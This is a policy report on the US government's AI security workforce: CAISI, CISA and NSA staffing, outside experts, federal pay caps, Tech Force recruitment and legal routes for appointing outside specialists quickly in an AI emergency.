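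Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the AI industry. Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. In an emergency, CAISI's experts would need quick access to decision-makers, and so far they have had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's export controls took it offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected that decision.

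The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House bill, would strengthen CAISI's legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, less than IFP's limited version would cost. Obernolte offered amendments to authorise $100 million instead and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader House draft would provide $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

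Permanent legal status for CAISI might reassure candidates who fear that the next administration will close it. But CAISI could not hire anyone with the authorised $20 million until Congress also appropriated the money.

CAISI also runs the government's closest equivalent to a shared pool of AI testers. The TRAINS Taskforce brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its members advise on evaluations and may take part, so they would know whom to call in a crisis. But they all have other jobs, and the taskforce exists for research and testing.

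### CISA

CISA is about a hundred times larger than CAISI, and its headcount is easier to track. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in the latest count in MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026). The acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress in March 2026 that the number had fallen further during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, but he gave no new figure.

Most of the losses came in the first half of 2025, when nearly 1,000 people left. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 600 of them took a buyout, and cites an internal memo saying that virtually all of the senior officials had gone. The agency also dismissed probationary employees, including members of its red teams, according to Bhakta's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026). The red team members would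 have been good candidates to retrain in AI security because their job already involved breaking into systems.

The administration has defended the cuts as a return to CISA's core mission, but some Republicans think the agency lost people it needed. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* quotes Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that many of the "best and brightest" had left.

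By 2026, the administration was trying to rebuild CISA's workforce. In March, Andersen planned to hire more than 300 people. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he wanted roughly 600 and would probably need a year to find them. In late November, the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles, expected more than 400 others in the coming months, and had waived limits on its hiring.

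If CISA hires all of these people and nobody else leaves, it will have about 3,000 employees, some 300 fewer than in January 2025. This estimate assumes that CISA had 2,389 employees when the hiring began, which may be too high. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would also eliminate nearly 900 more positions.

These figures cover everyone at CISA, from lawyers to the regional staff who advise water companies, so they are a poor guide to how many people could examine an AI model. One interviewee told O'Brien and colleagues that the cybersecurity division was the core of CISA's technical talent. Some AI expertise may have developed there since, because CISA is helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models the government should scrutinize. But IFP found that in the spring of 2026, CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its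 release. Without access, analysts cannot learn how such a model behaves or prepare for its misuse.

The new recruits may not fill this gap either. Andersen is prioritizing operational teams and regional staff, and about 250 recruits were still waiting for clearances in September, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

Five House Democrats have asked GAO to examine how the size and composition of CISA's workforce have changed over five years and what data CISA uses to plan its hiring, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'*. If GAO takes this on, it should ask specifically about AI skills, or it may produce another total that doesn't distinguish AI security specialists from other staff.

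The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps hired roughly 50 people in 2024, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a number of them have since resigned or accepted the administration's offer to leave. The corps mainly helped the department adopt AI.

### The NSA, the Pentagon and the national laboratories

The NSA may employ more AI security specialists than any civilian agency, but outsiders cannot check this. It is among the world's most capable hacking organisations, and its AI Security Center helps protect the AI in national security systems and at defence contractors. The size of the centre's staff is secret. This seriously weakens any estimate of the government's total, because people who attack and defend networks for the NSA have much of the background that AI security requires, and they already have clearances. The CIA also has AI specialists, but their number is unknown too.

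The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office mainly works to speed up the military's use of AI rather than to respond to crises. In 2025 it lost several senior leaders and began reporting to an undersecretary instead of the higher-ranking deputy secretary of defense. GAO also expects the office to organise the count of the Pentagon's AI workforce.

Two other agencies run some of the most relevant research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme called SABER that tests how well battlefield AI systems withstand attack. Its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, spent years on TrojAI, a programme on finding hidden backdoors, the skill needed in the power-grid scenario. TrojAI was due to finish in 2025. Both agencies mostly pay outside teams to do their research, so their own staff may be more useful for identifying outside experts than for doing the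 forensic work.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are probably the government's best-equipped source of help. They have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience with nuclear, chemical and biological threats. In 2025 they also had access to OpenAI's reasoning models through a partnership. A current or former official told O'Brien and colleagues that the laboratories have more expertise than people generally realise, although they too struggle to recruit.

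There is no public figure for how many researchers at the national laboratories work on AI security. Contractors run most of these laboratories, so a count of federal employees would leave out most of the people who work there. An inventory of AI security specialists would have to specifically include the contractors' employees.

### Why experts in two fields are so scarce

Interviewees told O'Brien and colleagues that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and another relevant field are exceedingly rare. One reason is that learning both takes many years, and few careers reward it. For example, a person would need years in a laboratory to judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and years in machine learning to find out why the model produced them.

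Federal hiring makes the shortage worse because agencies often look for traditional credentials. A biologist who taught herself to test language models may look underqualified for a computer science post and an odd fit for a biology one.

The shortage differs by field. In cybersecurity, the government could teach some of its existing experts about AI, but it lacks managers who understand both subjects and can run a project. In biology, one interviewee described a continuing loss of people from government, although some groups of experts remain at the national laboratories, in NIST's CAISI, and in a NIST division that studies biological systems and materials. A Democratic congressman quoted in FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios touts 'incredible' interest in Tech Force* said NIST had fired more than 400 employees under the Trump administration, but he did not say how many worked on AI or biology.

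The cybersecurity gap may therefore be easier to fill with existing government staff than the biology gap. An agency could have experienced network defenders work alongside model evaluators for a year. The government may have to look outside its own workforce for biology experts, who are also scarce there.

### Where the specialists outside government work

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of AI technical expertise is outside the federal government. They don't give totals for experts inside or outside government, and the NSA's secrecy makes an exact comparison impossible. But leading AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, so they are very likely right. The table summarises the strengths and weaknesses of each group.

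| Where they work | Examples | Why they would be useful | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Nearly every kind of specialist, with daily experience of the newest models | Many are foreign nationals; high pay and company shares make government service costly or awkward |
| Large technology and security companies | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike | Experience of securing models at scale; a higher share of US citizens | Often less knowledge of how the most advanced models work inside |
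| Start-ups | Anduril, Shield AI | Detailed knowledge of particular products, such as military drones | A narrow range of skills; pay often depends on shares |
| Universities | Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley | Deep theory; few financial conflicts; breaks in the academic year | Little experience of emergencies; many foreign students; scattered and frequently changing staff |
| FFRDCs | MITRE, RAND, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory | Many people with clearances and existing ties to agencies | Too few AI specialists to meet the need alone |
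| Nonprofits | Redwood Research, FAR.AI, METR | Rare skills in testing and controlling models; a sense of public purpose | Very small numbers |
| Independent researchers | People with several part-time affiliations | Flexible schedules and unusual specialities | Often no advanced degree, so hiring filters may reject them |

Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which work for the government without being part of it, are the easiest place to start. Their staff know how agencies operate, and many could see classified evidence on the first day. A few university centres that do long-term work for the Pentagon, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, have similar ties.

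But if a company's newest model behaves in a way nobody has seen before, the people who built it will probably understand it best, so the government would need them even if it had plenty of other specialists. It would also need someone outside the company to check their conclusions. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR could be especially valuable for this, despite their small numbers.

The IAPS map covers only US citizens, because responders often need clearances. IAPS cites research showing that most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and concludes that they are largely ineligible for classified work. That conclusion is probably too strong, because immigrants who have become citizens can obtain clearances, so the share born abroad overstates the share who are ineligible. Non-citizens might also be able to help with any parts of an emergency response that involve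 no classified material.

Nobody has a full list of AI security specialists outside government. Companies are reluctant to reveal how many specialists they have and what they work on, since this could expose their plans to competitors. Researchers also change jobs so often that a list would be inaccurate within months. NIST has a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations that support its AI work. NIST could ask each one for an emergency contact and a rough description of the skills it could offer, and update the answers every few months.

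## Federal pay, recruitment drives and retention

The government can rarely match what the leading AI companies pay. In 2026, most federal civilian employees could earn no more than $197,200 in salary, however scarce their skills. Some agencies can pay more. Since 2023, two administrations have run recruitment drives that together brought in several hundred technologists, but neither administration seems to have counted how many of them work on AI security.

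### How the pay cap works

A General Schedule salary consists of a national base rate, set by grade and step, plus a locality payment, a percentage of that rate that depends on where the employee works. In 2026 the locality payment is 46.34% in the San Francisco area, according to FedWeek's *Salary Table 2026-SF*, and 17.06% in places without a rate of their own, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-RUS*.

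By law, the two parts together cannot exceed the rate for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists that rate as $197,200.

The cap matters most in expensive cities and at the top of the scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays its staff on a parallel scale, and its *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* lists the rates for the Dallas area. Grade 15 pay there starts at $160,836 and reaches $193,005 at step 7. Steps 8, 9 and 10 all pay $197,200.

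With San Francisco's locality payment, the same grade would start at about $185,000 and reach the cap at step 3. An employee normally needs 16 years to move from step 3 to step 10, and would get no raise during that time unless the cap went up.

The cap rises slowly. In *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, Kupor (2025) announced a 1% increase for 2026 and left the locality percentages unchanged. For 2027, House appropriators proposed raises of 5% to 7% for troops but apparently none for the Pentagon's more than 700,000 civilians, according to Federal News Network's *House lawmakers back 2027 military pay raise* (2026).

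A second limit applies to salary and bonuses combined. It is $253,100 for most employees in 2026, and agencies generally must defer anything above it until the following year. Some senior staff have a higher limit of $292,300, the vice president's official salary.

### Ways round the cap

OPM can set special salary rates for occupations where agencies struggle to recruit or keep people. It did this in January 2026, giving certain law enforcement staff a total raise of 3.8%. But special rates are subject to the same Level IV cap, so they would not raise the pay of an engineer in San Francisco who already earns $197,200. They are more useful in the middle grades and in cheaper cities.

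Agencies can also create senior-level, scientific or professional posts for experts who are not executives. According to Kupor's memo, these posts pay between $151,661 and $228,000, but the maximum is $209,600 if OPM has not certified the agency's system for appraising such staff.

Critical position pay allows even higher salaries, up to Level I of the Executive Schedule ($253,100), or more if the president approves. To use it, an agency must persuade OPM, which consults the White House budget office, that a post needs exceptional expertise and is crucial to the agency's mission. The law allows at most 800 such posts across the government at one time, and agencies have used far fewer.

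The Pentagon has its own system, the Cyber Excepted Service, which covers thousands of civilian jobs at US Cyber Command and in other cyber units. Managers can recruit without a standard competition and offer extra pay steps and supplements based on the local market. However, the supplements have generally stopped at Level IV too, so the system offers an experienced engineer a faster appointment but not much more money.

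The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which opened in November 2021, is the most generous of these systems. It bases pay on skills instead of a GS grade. Salaries can reach the vice president's $292,300 or, in exceptional cases, 150% of Level I, which is $379,650 in 2026.

The department planned to hire 150 people through this system in its first year and fell well short. In late 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, said the agency would make more use of it to recruit "critical cyber talent at market rates", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The system would be the obvious way for CISA to hire AI security specialists, unless the agency fills these posts with network analysts first.

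Almost any agency can pay recruitment and retention bonuses. A recruitment bonus is normally up to 25% of salary for each year the recruit promises to stay, for up to four years. A retention bonus, also normally up to 25%, is for someone who would probably leave without it. Agencies can pay up to 50% in some cases.

Bonuses need careful targeting, though. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general criticised CISA for paying cybersecurity retention bonuses to employees whose jobs were not mainly about cybersecurity. An agency that can't identify its AI security staff could easily make the same mistake.

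### What one engineer could be offered

The table shows the most the government could pay in a year, under the 2026 limits, to an engineer in San Francisco who has ten years' experience and can find backdoors in AI models.

| Offer | Who can make it | Maximum for the year |
|---|---|---|
| GS-15 salary, step 3 or above | Any agency on the General Schedule | $197,200 |
| Special salary rate | Agencies with OPM's approval for the occupation | $197,200 |
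| Cyber Excepted Service | Pentagon cyber organisations | About $197,200 |
| Senior-level or scientific post | Agencies with such a post and a certified appraisal system | $228,000 |
| GS-15 salary with a 25% recruitment or retention bonus | Most agencies | $246,500 |
| Critical position pay | Agencies with OPM's approval for the post | $253,100 |
| Cybersecurity Talent Management System, normal limit | Homeland Security | $292,300 |
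| Cybersecurity Talent Management System, exceptional limit | Homeland Security | $379,650 |

Suppose an AI company offers her a salary of $320,000 and shares worth $300,000 a year. These figures are invented, and real offers vary enormously, but they show why it helps to compare salary and shares separately. An ordinary GS-15 offer is $122,800 below the company's salary. Homeland Security's normal limit is $27,700 below it, and its exceptional limit is higher than the company's salary.

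No agency can match the shares. When they are included, even the exceptional offer falls about $240,000 short. An engineer who doubts that the shares will hold their value, or who can't sell them for years, might discount them heavily, but one who has watched colleagues get rich from their shares probably won't.

Better use of the existing exceptions could close much of the gap in salary but little of the gap in total pay. Paying 100 engineers $292,300 instead of $197,200 would cost an extra $9.5 million a year, before benefits. That sum is negligible for the Pentagon, but it is almost as much as Congress gave CAISI for all of fiscal year 2026.

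Higher pay has a drawback for people who expect to return to industry. Anyone whose basic pay is at least $197,220 faces extra restrictions after leaving, chiefly a one-year limit on lobbying their old agency or representing others before it.

### The AI Talent Surge and the AI Corps

President Biden started the National AI Talent Surge with his executive order on AI in October 2023. By the end of March 2024, the government had made at least 172 "AI and AI-enabling" hires, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The administration later reported more than 200.

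"AI-enabling" jobs ranged from building and testing models to managing products, protecting privacy and civil rights, and recruiting other technologists. The surge's stated purposes were to use AI in government, write and enforce AI policy, and support research. Some recruits may have tested models for dangerous flaws, but the task force did not count them separately.

Agencies outside the Pentagon planned to hire more than 500 additional people by September 2025 and said they needed over 350 beyond that. The Pentagon planned more than 9,000 AI and AI-enabling hires by the same date, but that figure is an unreliable measure of specialists because the department could not say at the time who belonged to its AI workforce. The hiring freeze of January 2025 interrupted these plans.

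Two fellowship programmes received over 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in the two weeks after Biden's order. The US Digital Service, a team of senior technologists in the White House, drew 3,109 new applicants, of whom 507 had AI or AI-enabling expertise. By the end of March, it had hired one person with such expertise.

These numbers suggest that agencies were slow to hire applicants. The task force did not say how many applicants were good enough, so the numbers don't show that hundreds of people with rare security skills were waiting to join.

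Homeland Security's AI Corps was one of the surge's better-known results. The department recruited its roughly 50 members for projects on air travel, border security, child sexual exploitation and cyber defence. It used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip rating and ranking candidates, and it hired quickly. The corps later lost a number of those members, which is a warning against relying on faster hiring alone.

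The Trump administration closed 18F, a group of technologists at the General Services Administration, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. OPM figures show the government lost more than 16,500 IT workers between January 2025 and the late spring of 2026.

### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, Kupor told agencies that the government had "critical skills gaps" in AI, cybersecurity and data science (Bogardus, 2025, *Trump team plans ‘US Tech Force’*), and he announced the US Tech Force the same day. Its 1,000 two-year posts were mostly for people early in their careers and paid about $130,000 to $195,000 (Duffy, *US government launches ‘Tech Force’ to hire AI talent*). OPM hoped that most of the recruits would be at work by the end of March 2026.

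That salary range is attractive for a young engineer. It also ends just below the GS cap, so a recruit with a few years' experience may earn nearly as much as the agency's best AI specialist, who is already at the cap. Permanent staff could resent this, although OPM might reasonably reply that the solution is to pay the specialist more.

OPM assesses Tech Force applicants centrally and sends agencies shared lists of people they can hire. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that by April 2026 OPM had three lists with just over 700 names. But OPM Director Scott Kupor was not certain then that anyone had started work.

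In May, OPM said it had hired about 200 people, around 10 of whom had started. About 60 were at work by June and roughly 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. OPM still expects to reach 1,000.

The programme has therefore delivered half of its target about eight months late. It recovered well after a very slow start. Its intake of 500 technologists is larger than the Biden administration reported for its surge, but small compared with the loss of 16,500 IT staff.

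The main delays seem to have come after OPM found the candidates. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that agencies took a long time to bring in even the people Tech Force sent them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approvals for cloud services, wrote in an August post that hiring had been difficult because of veterans' preference, which gives eligible former service members an advantage in getting federal jobs. His employer temporarily put him on leave because of the post.

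Tech Force also plans to borrow managers from technology companies. The managers would take unpaid leave to serve, and the first was due to start at OPM around the end of May 2026. They could be more useful in AI security than the younger recruits, since agencies lack people who can run projects that combine AI and cybersecurity.

### How many recruits work on AI security

There is no public count, but the job titles give some indication. The first two lists in April contained 353 candidates for software engineering and 201 for data science. The third had 163 candidates, including product managers and some more engineers and data scientists. None of the three lists was for cybersecurity roles.

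OPM was only then opening a separate Tech Force job for information cybersecurity specialists, after agencies asked for one. OPM described it as a way to recruit people to protect federal systems and infrastructure. The work is valuable, but most of it is probably conventional network defence, which an applicant could do well without having examined an AI model.

The projects Kupor described at the launch also mainly involved using AI. They included putting advanced AI into drones, building a savings-account platform at the tax agency and improving intelligence work at the State Department. IBTimes UK reported that in late November the White House described the nearly 500 recruits as engineers hired to secure government systems, but the April lists do not support that description of the whole programme.

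If one recruit in ten worked on AI security, a generous assumption, that would be 50 people spread across the government, most of them early in their careers. They could help a senior investigator, for instance by collecting logs or running tests, but few could lead the investigation of a backdoor in the power grid's defences.

OPM could settle the matter cheaply by asking agencies to label the recruits' jobs with the NICE Framework's AI security competency.

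### The executive order and the defence bill

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave OPM 60 days to expand Tech Force's routes for hiring and placing cybersecurity specialists. The instruction is one sentence in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order mostly about defending computer systems and testing AI models. It sets no hiring target, provides no new money and does not mention AI security as a separate skill.

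According to *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026), the Pentagon launched War Force, its own recruitment effort under Tech Force, at the end of June. NASA already had one, and Kupor said in November that OPM planned more for other departments. A recruitment effort for AI security would fit this pattern, and agencies could base its job descriptions on the specialist categories that O'Brien and colleagues propose.

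In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans. It also set a goal for at least 33% of hires from outside government to be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). That could build a good workforce by the 2030s, but it poorly suits AI security in the short term because the scarcest people have years of experience in two fields.

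Congress has considered two pilot programmes in the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. A House subcommittee's draft would test bringing Tech Force into the Pentagon, with hiring based on demonstrated skills. The second pilot would test faster ways to recruit people in critical technologies, with AI first on the list, according to *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

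ARI thinks both pilots are too limited. The first depends on how large Tech Force becomes and how long it lasts, and the second will end without committing the Pentagon to lasting changes in hiring or pay. ARI wants Congress to create a separate pay system for AI and data science jobs in national security, exempt from the current caps. It cites the Cyber Excepted Service, which is a good precedent for leaving the GS scale but a weaker one for paying market salaries. Homeland Security's system would be a better model.

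ARI also proposes a scholarship-for-service programme that would pay for graduate study in AI in return for a period of government work. Its model is CyberCorps, an existing federal scholarship for cybersecurity students. The idea is to recruit people when the gap between government and company pay is smallest.

This approach could work well if the jobs exist when the students graduate. After the 2025 hiring freeze, some CyberCorps graduates could not find the government posts they had promised to take and risked their scholarships becoming loans they had to repay. A new programme would need to guarantee graduates a post, or at least cancel the debt if the government does not provide one. Even then, it would take several years to produce its first specialists.

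The bill's future is uncertain. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to it.

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, which left the outgoing Congress little time to negotiate a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In early December, lawmakers were still arguing over provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The hiring pilots could easily fail with the bill, even though they are not what is holding it up.

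### Pay, job security and the work itself

Designers of federal recruitment drives generally agree that pay is a problem. The Biden administration's task force acknowledged that the government could not match private salaries for technical jobs. ARI argues that no recruitment pilot or career track can reach its full potential while pay caps remain.

Pay doesn't explain the departures of 2025 very well. The GS scale had been uncompetitive for years without causing such losses at CISA. In 2025, the administration began offering buyouts and dismissing staff, and it reportedly moved some to immigration enforcement. "I don't know anyone who wanted to leave," a former senior official told Axios, according to IBTimes UK.

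The official's remark is one person's impression, and a buyout is a financial reason to leave. Still, a higher salary would not have protected someone whose job the government had decided to cut. The same is true across the Pentagon, which lost nearly 93,000 civilian employees between December 2024 and March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *5 NDAA proposals that could impact DoD employees* (2026). House members have proposed protecting some groups from future layoffs, including teachers, health workers and shipyard staff, but Federal News Network does not list AI or cybersecurity specialists among them.

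Job insecurity may not much bother a 25-year-old who plans to spend two years in government and then join a company. It is probably a bigger worry for a mid-career specialist with a family, who would give up unvested shares for a post that might be cut in the next budget. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, has warned that CISA will also struggle to win back former staff after officials publicly criticised the agency.

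Slow hiring decisions also deter candidates. A strong candidate may have another offer within two weeks, and most of Tech Force's early hires were still waiting to start in May. There is less direct evidence that poor tools deter people, but CISA's lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 suggests that an AI security engineer there might have had weaker tools than a junior researcher at a company.

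Access that no AI company can offer its employees could also become the government's best selling point. Under the June executive order, AI developers can voluntarily give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A government specialist could therefore compare unreleased models from several rival companies while drawing on secret intelligence about how foreign states attack them.

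The mission also attracts people. The thousands of applications in 2023 and 2024 show that many technologists will consider public service even though they know roughly what it pays. Kupor made a slightly different case, telling reporters that Tech Force members would learn a lot from very hard problems and could then return to the private sector to earn more.

That offer is honest and probably effective for young engineers, but it presents leaving as a normal outcome. It is too early to know how many will stay, since most will not finish their two years until 2028.

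For permanent AI security staff, the most promising approach is probably to hire a few senior people at the highest salaries the law allows and give them secure posts and early access to new models. Homeland Security could try this without waiting for Congress. But some of the best specialists will always prefer to stay at the companies that build the models, and the government would need another way to get their help in a crisis.

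## Legal routes for appointing outside experts quickly

Several laws let agencies appoint an outside expert for a few days or months without holding a competition. These routes should be much faster than ordinary hiring, but if an agency starts the paperwork after a crisis begins, the worst of the crisis may be over before the expert arrives.

### How long federal hiring takes

The federal government took an average of 101.2 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2023, a day longer than in 2022 and four days longer than in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. The average barely changed in 2024. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) keeps the hiring target at 80 days for 2026 and 2027.

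OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* cover 24 large agencies and measure the time from when a manager confirms the need to hire until the new employee's first day at work. Agencies also report a shorter period, which ends when the candidate accepts a tentative offer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) gives an average of 55 days to an accepted offer, which leaves another 46 days before the person starts.

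The special routes mostly shorten the first of these periods, because they let an agency skip steps such as ranking applicants. They do much less to speed up security checks, entry forms and computer accounts. If those took as long as usual, an agency that chose an expert on the first day of a crisis would still wait more than six weeks for that person to arrive.

Careful selection also takes time. FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds* reports that GAO took an average of 105.4 days to fill IT management posts in fiscal year 2024, compared with 94.6 days on OPM's dashboard. GAO's personnel office attributed the longer process partly to interview panels with subject experts. An agency looking for someone to find a backdoor in an AI model would want such a panel too, so it would do better to hold the interviews before it needs the person.

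### Loans from universities and nonprofits

An Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment lets a university, FFRDC, nonprofit or other eligible body lend staff to a federal agency. For-profit companies cannot take part, even public benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose. O'Brien and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of the IPA, because companies employ so many of the specialists. Independent researchers cannot take part either, since they have no employer to lend them.

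To arrange an assignment, the agency first finds a candidate who has worked for the lender for at least 90 days. A nonprofit that is new to the scheme must show the agency proof of its tax status, and the agency then certifies the nonprofit. The two sides negotiate the duties, schedule and costs, and their lawyers review the agreement. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal management, estimates that the process takes three to six months on average from the first paperwork to the first day of work, and sometimes a year, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

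In an emergency, an agency might be able to negotiate a single agreement in days, but O'Brien and colleagues think the legal review alone could take around two weeks or more if the agency approached several institutions at once. A nonprofit can get certified only once it has a particular candidate for an assignment. Certification is permanent and may apply across the government, so one early loan from a small organisation such as METR would make its later loans easier.

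The main attraction is that the agency and the lender can divide the costs however they like, with the agency paying all, some or none of the person's salary. A charitable foundation can give the lender money to cover the salary, so a university researcher could keep her normal pay at no cost to the government.

The borrowed expert can do most kinds of work, including leading a project, assigning tasks and setting deadlines, but cannot supervise federal employees, for example by writing their annual appraisals. That restriction would rarely matter in a crisis. An agreement can last two years, with one extension of up to two more. After four continuous years, the expert must return to the lender for at least 12 months.

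The agreement can also provide for intermittent work, with no regular days or hours, so an agency could sign it now and call on the person only in an emergency. However, the lender can end the assignment at any time, and OPM only advises giving 30 days' notice where possible. The assignment also ends automatically if the expert leaves the lender. AI researchers change jobs often, so an agency that relied on these agreements would need to check regularly that they were still in force.

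### Experts and consultants from any employer

A federal law, 5 U.S.C. 3109, lets agencies appoint experts and consultants regardless of who employs them, including people at AI companies and people with no employer. OPM's *Expert and Consultant Pay* explains that an agency can use the law only if an appropriation or another law allows it, but nearly all agencies have this permission.

The agency can approach the person directly. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), it does not have to hold a competitive examination, classify the job or use General Schedule pay rates. It must still record the person's duties and check that the role stays within the law. This internal check is probably the main legal source of delay.

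An audit of the FTC shows how the check can grow. O'Brien and colleagues report that the agency's inspector general found no documented process for finding unpaid experts and consultants, and recommended a written agreement for each one. That is reasonable, but ten new experts would mean ten agreements for the agency's lawyers to review. The FTC had little practice with such appointments, with only nine of these unpaid positions in fiscal year 2021.

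An expert's pay cannot exceed the base rate for the top step of GS-15, which was about $163,000 a year in 2025, or roughly $625 for an eight-hour day. The expert can also waive this pay. Federal employees generally cannot accept a salary from anyone else for their government work, but the law exempts unpaid experts and consultants. An AI company could therefore keep paying its engineer as normal while she worked for the government without pay.

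The limits on what experts and consultants can do are more troublesome. According to the General Services Administration's internal guide, *Appointment of Consultants to FACA*, they cannot supervise staff, make final policy decisions, do the work of regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. The last restriction is particularly awkward because a shortage of specialists is the reason for calling them in.

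These limits make it easier for agencies that know little about AI to appoint experts. A department with no AI security staff can appoint a model evaluator without much worry, since none of its employees does that work. CAISI already employs model evaluators, so its lawyers might object to appointing another one this way, even though CAISI would be much better at judging the candidate.

An expert who works only intermittently can stay appointed indefinitely. Other initial appointments can last up to one year. The agency can keep renewing them if the expert works no more than 1,040 hours a year (half time), but normally only once if the expert works more.

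### Schedule A

Schedule A is the group of excepted-service authorities that OPM can grant without new legislation. One of them lets any agency fill a temporary post for which it has a "critical hiring need". The appointment lasts 30 days, and the agency can extend it once for another 30 if the work is essential. The appointee may come from a company and may do the same work as permanent staff.

O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could conceivably use this provision within days or a couple of weeks. But no one can serve under it for more than 60 days in any 12 months, which leaves little time for training, and a full investigation of a backdoor could take longer than that.

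A second provision covers scientific and technical experts whom an agency needs temporarily and intermittently "for consultation purposes". It resembles the expert and consultant law but has no ban on duplicating the work of regular staff. The appointment can continue indefinitely if the expert works less than half time. An agency's lawyers might question whether repairing a model counts as consultation, so the agency should settle this in advance.

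Agencies can also appoint college or university faculty to scientific, professional or analytical posts for up to 130 working days a year. Unlike an IPA assignment, this requires no agreement with the university. For an agency that has made no preparations, it is probably the simplest way to appoint a professor.

The exchange-fellowship provision, which is slower to set up, lets an agency design a programme that brings in experienced people from companies or elsewhere for up to four years. Such a programme could build useful links with an AI company, but an agency would struggle to create one during an emergency.

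Agencies generally pay Schedule A appointees on the General Schedule, and appointees cannot waive the pay. The Antideficiency Act generally prohibits agencies from accepting free work, except in emergencies involving life or property. A company engineer could receive both her company salary and federal pay if her employer agreed and the agency made her a special government employee (SGE), a status with lighter conflict-of-interest rules for people who serve at most 130 days a year.

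The US Tech Force started slowly even though OPM told agencies to hire its recruits under Schedule A, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Agencies did not have to rank applicants, but they still had to find the money and then choose, vet and onboard people. Making a few 30-day emergency appointments should be easier than filling hundreds of two-year jobs, but the same offices would handle them.

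How much time Schedule A saves is unclear. The Partnership for Public Service thinks a Schedule A appointment probably takes about as long as an IPA assignment, three to six months, which is no better than the 101-day average for all hires. The Institute for Law & AI says Schedule A is generally quicker than competitive hiring. OPM's time-to-hire data cannot resolve the disagreement because they do not separate hires by legal route.

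### Direct hire and the Pentagon's experts

Direct-hire authority is better suited to building a permanent team. OPM can grant it when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, and the authority waives veterans' preference and the rating and ranking of applicants. Government Executive (2024) reported that in late 2023 OPM approved it across the government for IT specialists, computer scientists and engineers working on AI, and for some analysts.

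However, a direct hire enters the competitive service. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* states that the authority cannot cover excepted-service posts. The agency must advertise the vacancy on USAJOBS and follow the rules giving priority to federal employees who have lost their jobs. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that direct hire occasionally takes only several days, not counting clearances and other checks. An agency could use direct hire for a short appointment, but managers with limited budgets may prefer to save it for someone who will stay.

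The Pentagon can also appoint "highly qualified experts" from outside the civil service under 5 U.S.C. 9903, for up to five years with a possible one-year extension. It can skip the usual competition and set their pay outside the General Schedule. It has used this authority to hire senior mentors, mostly retired generals and admirals, who advise on military exercises as needed.

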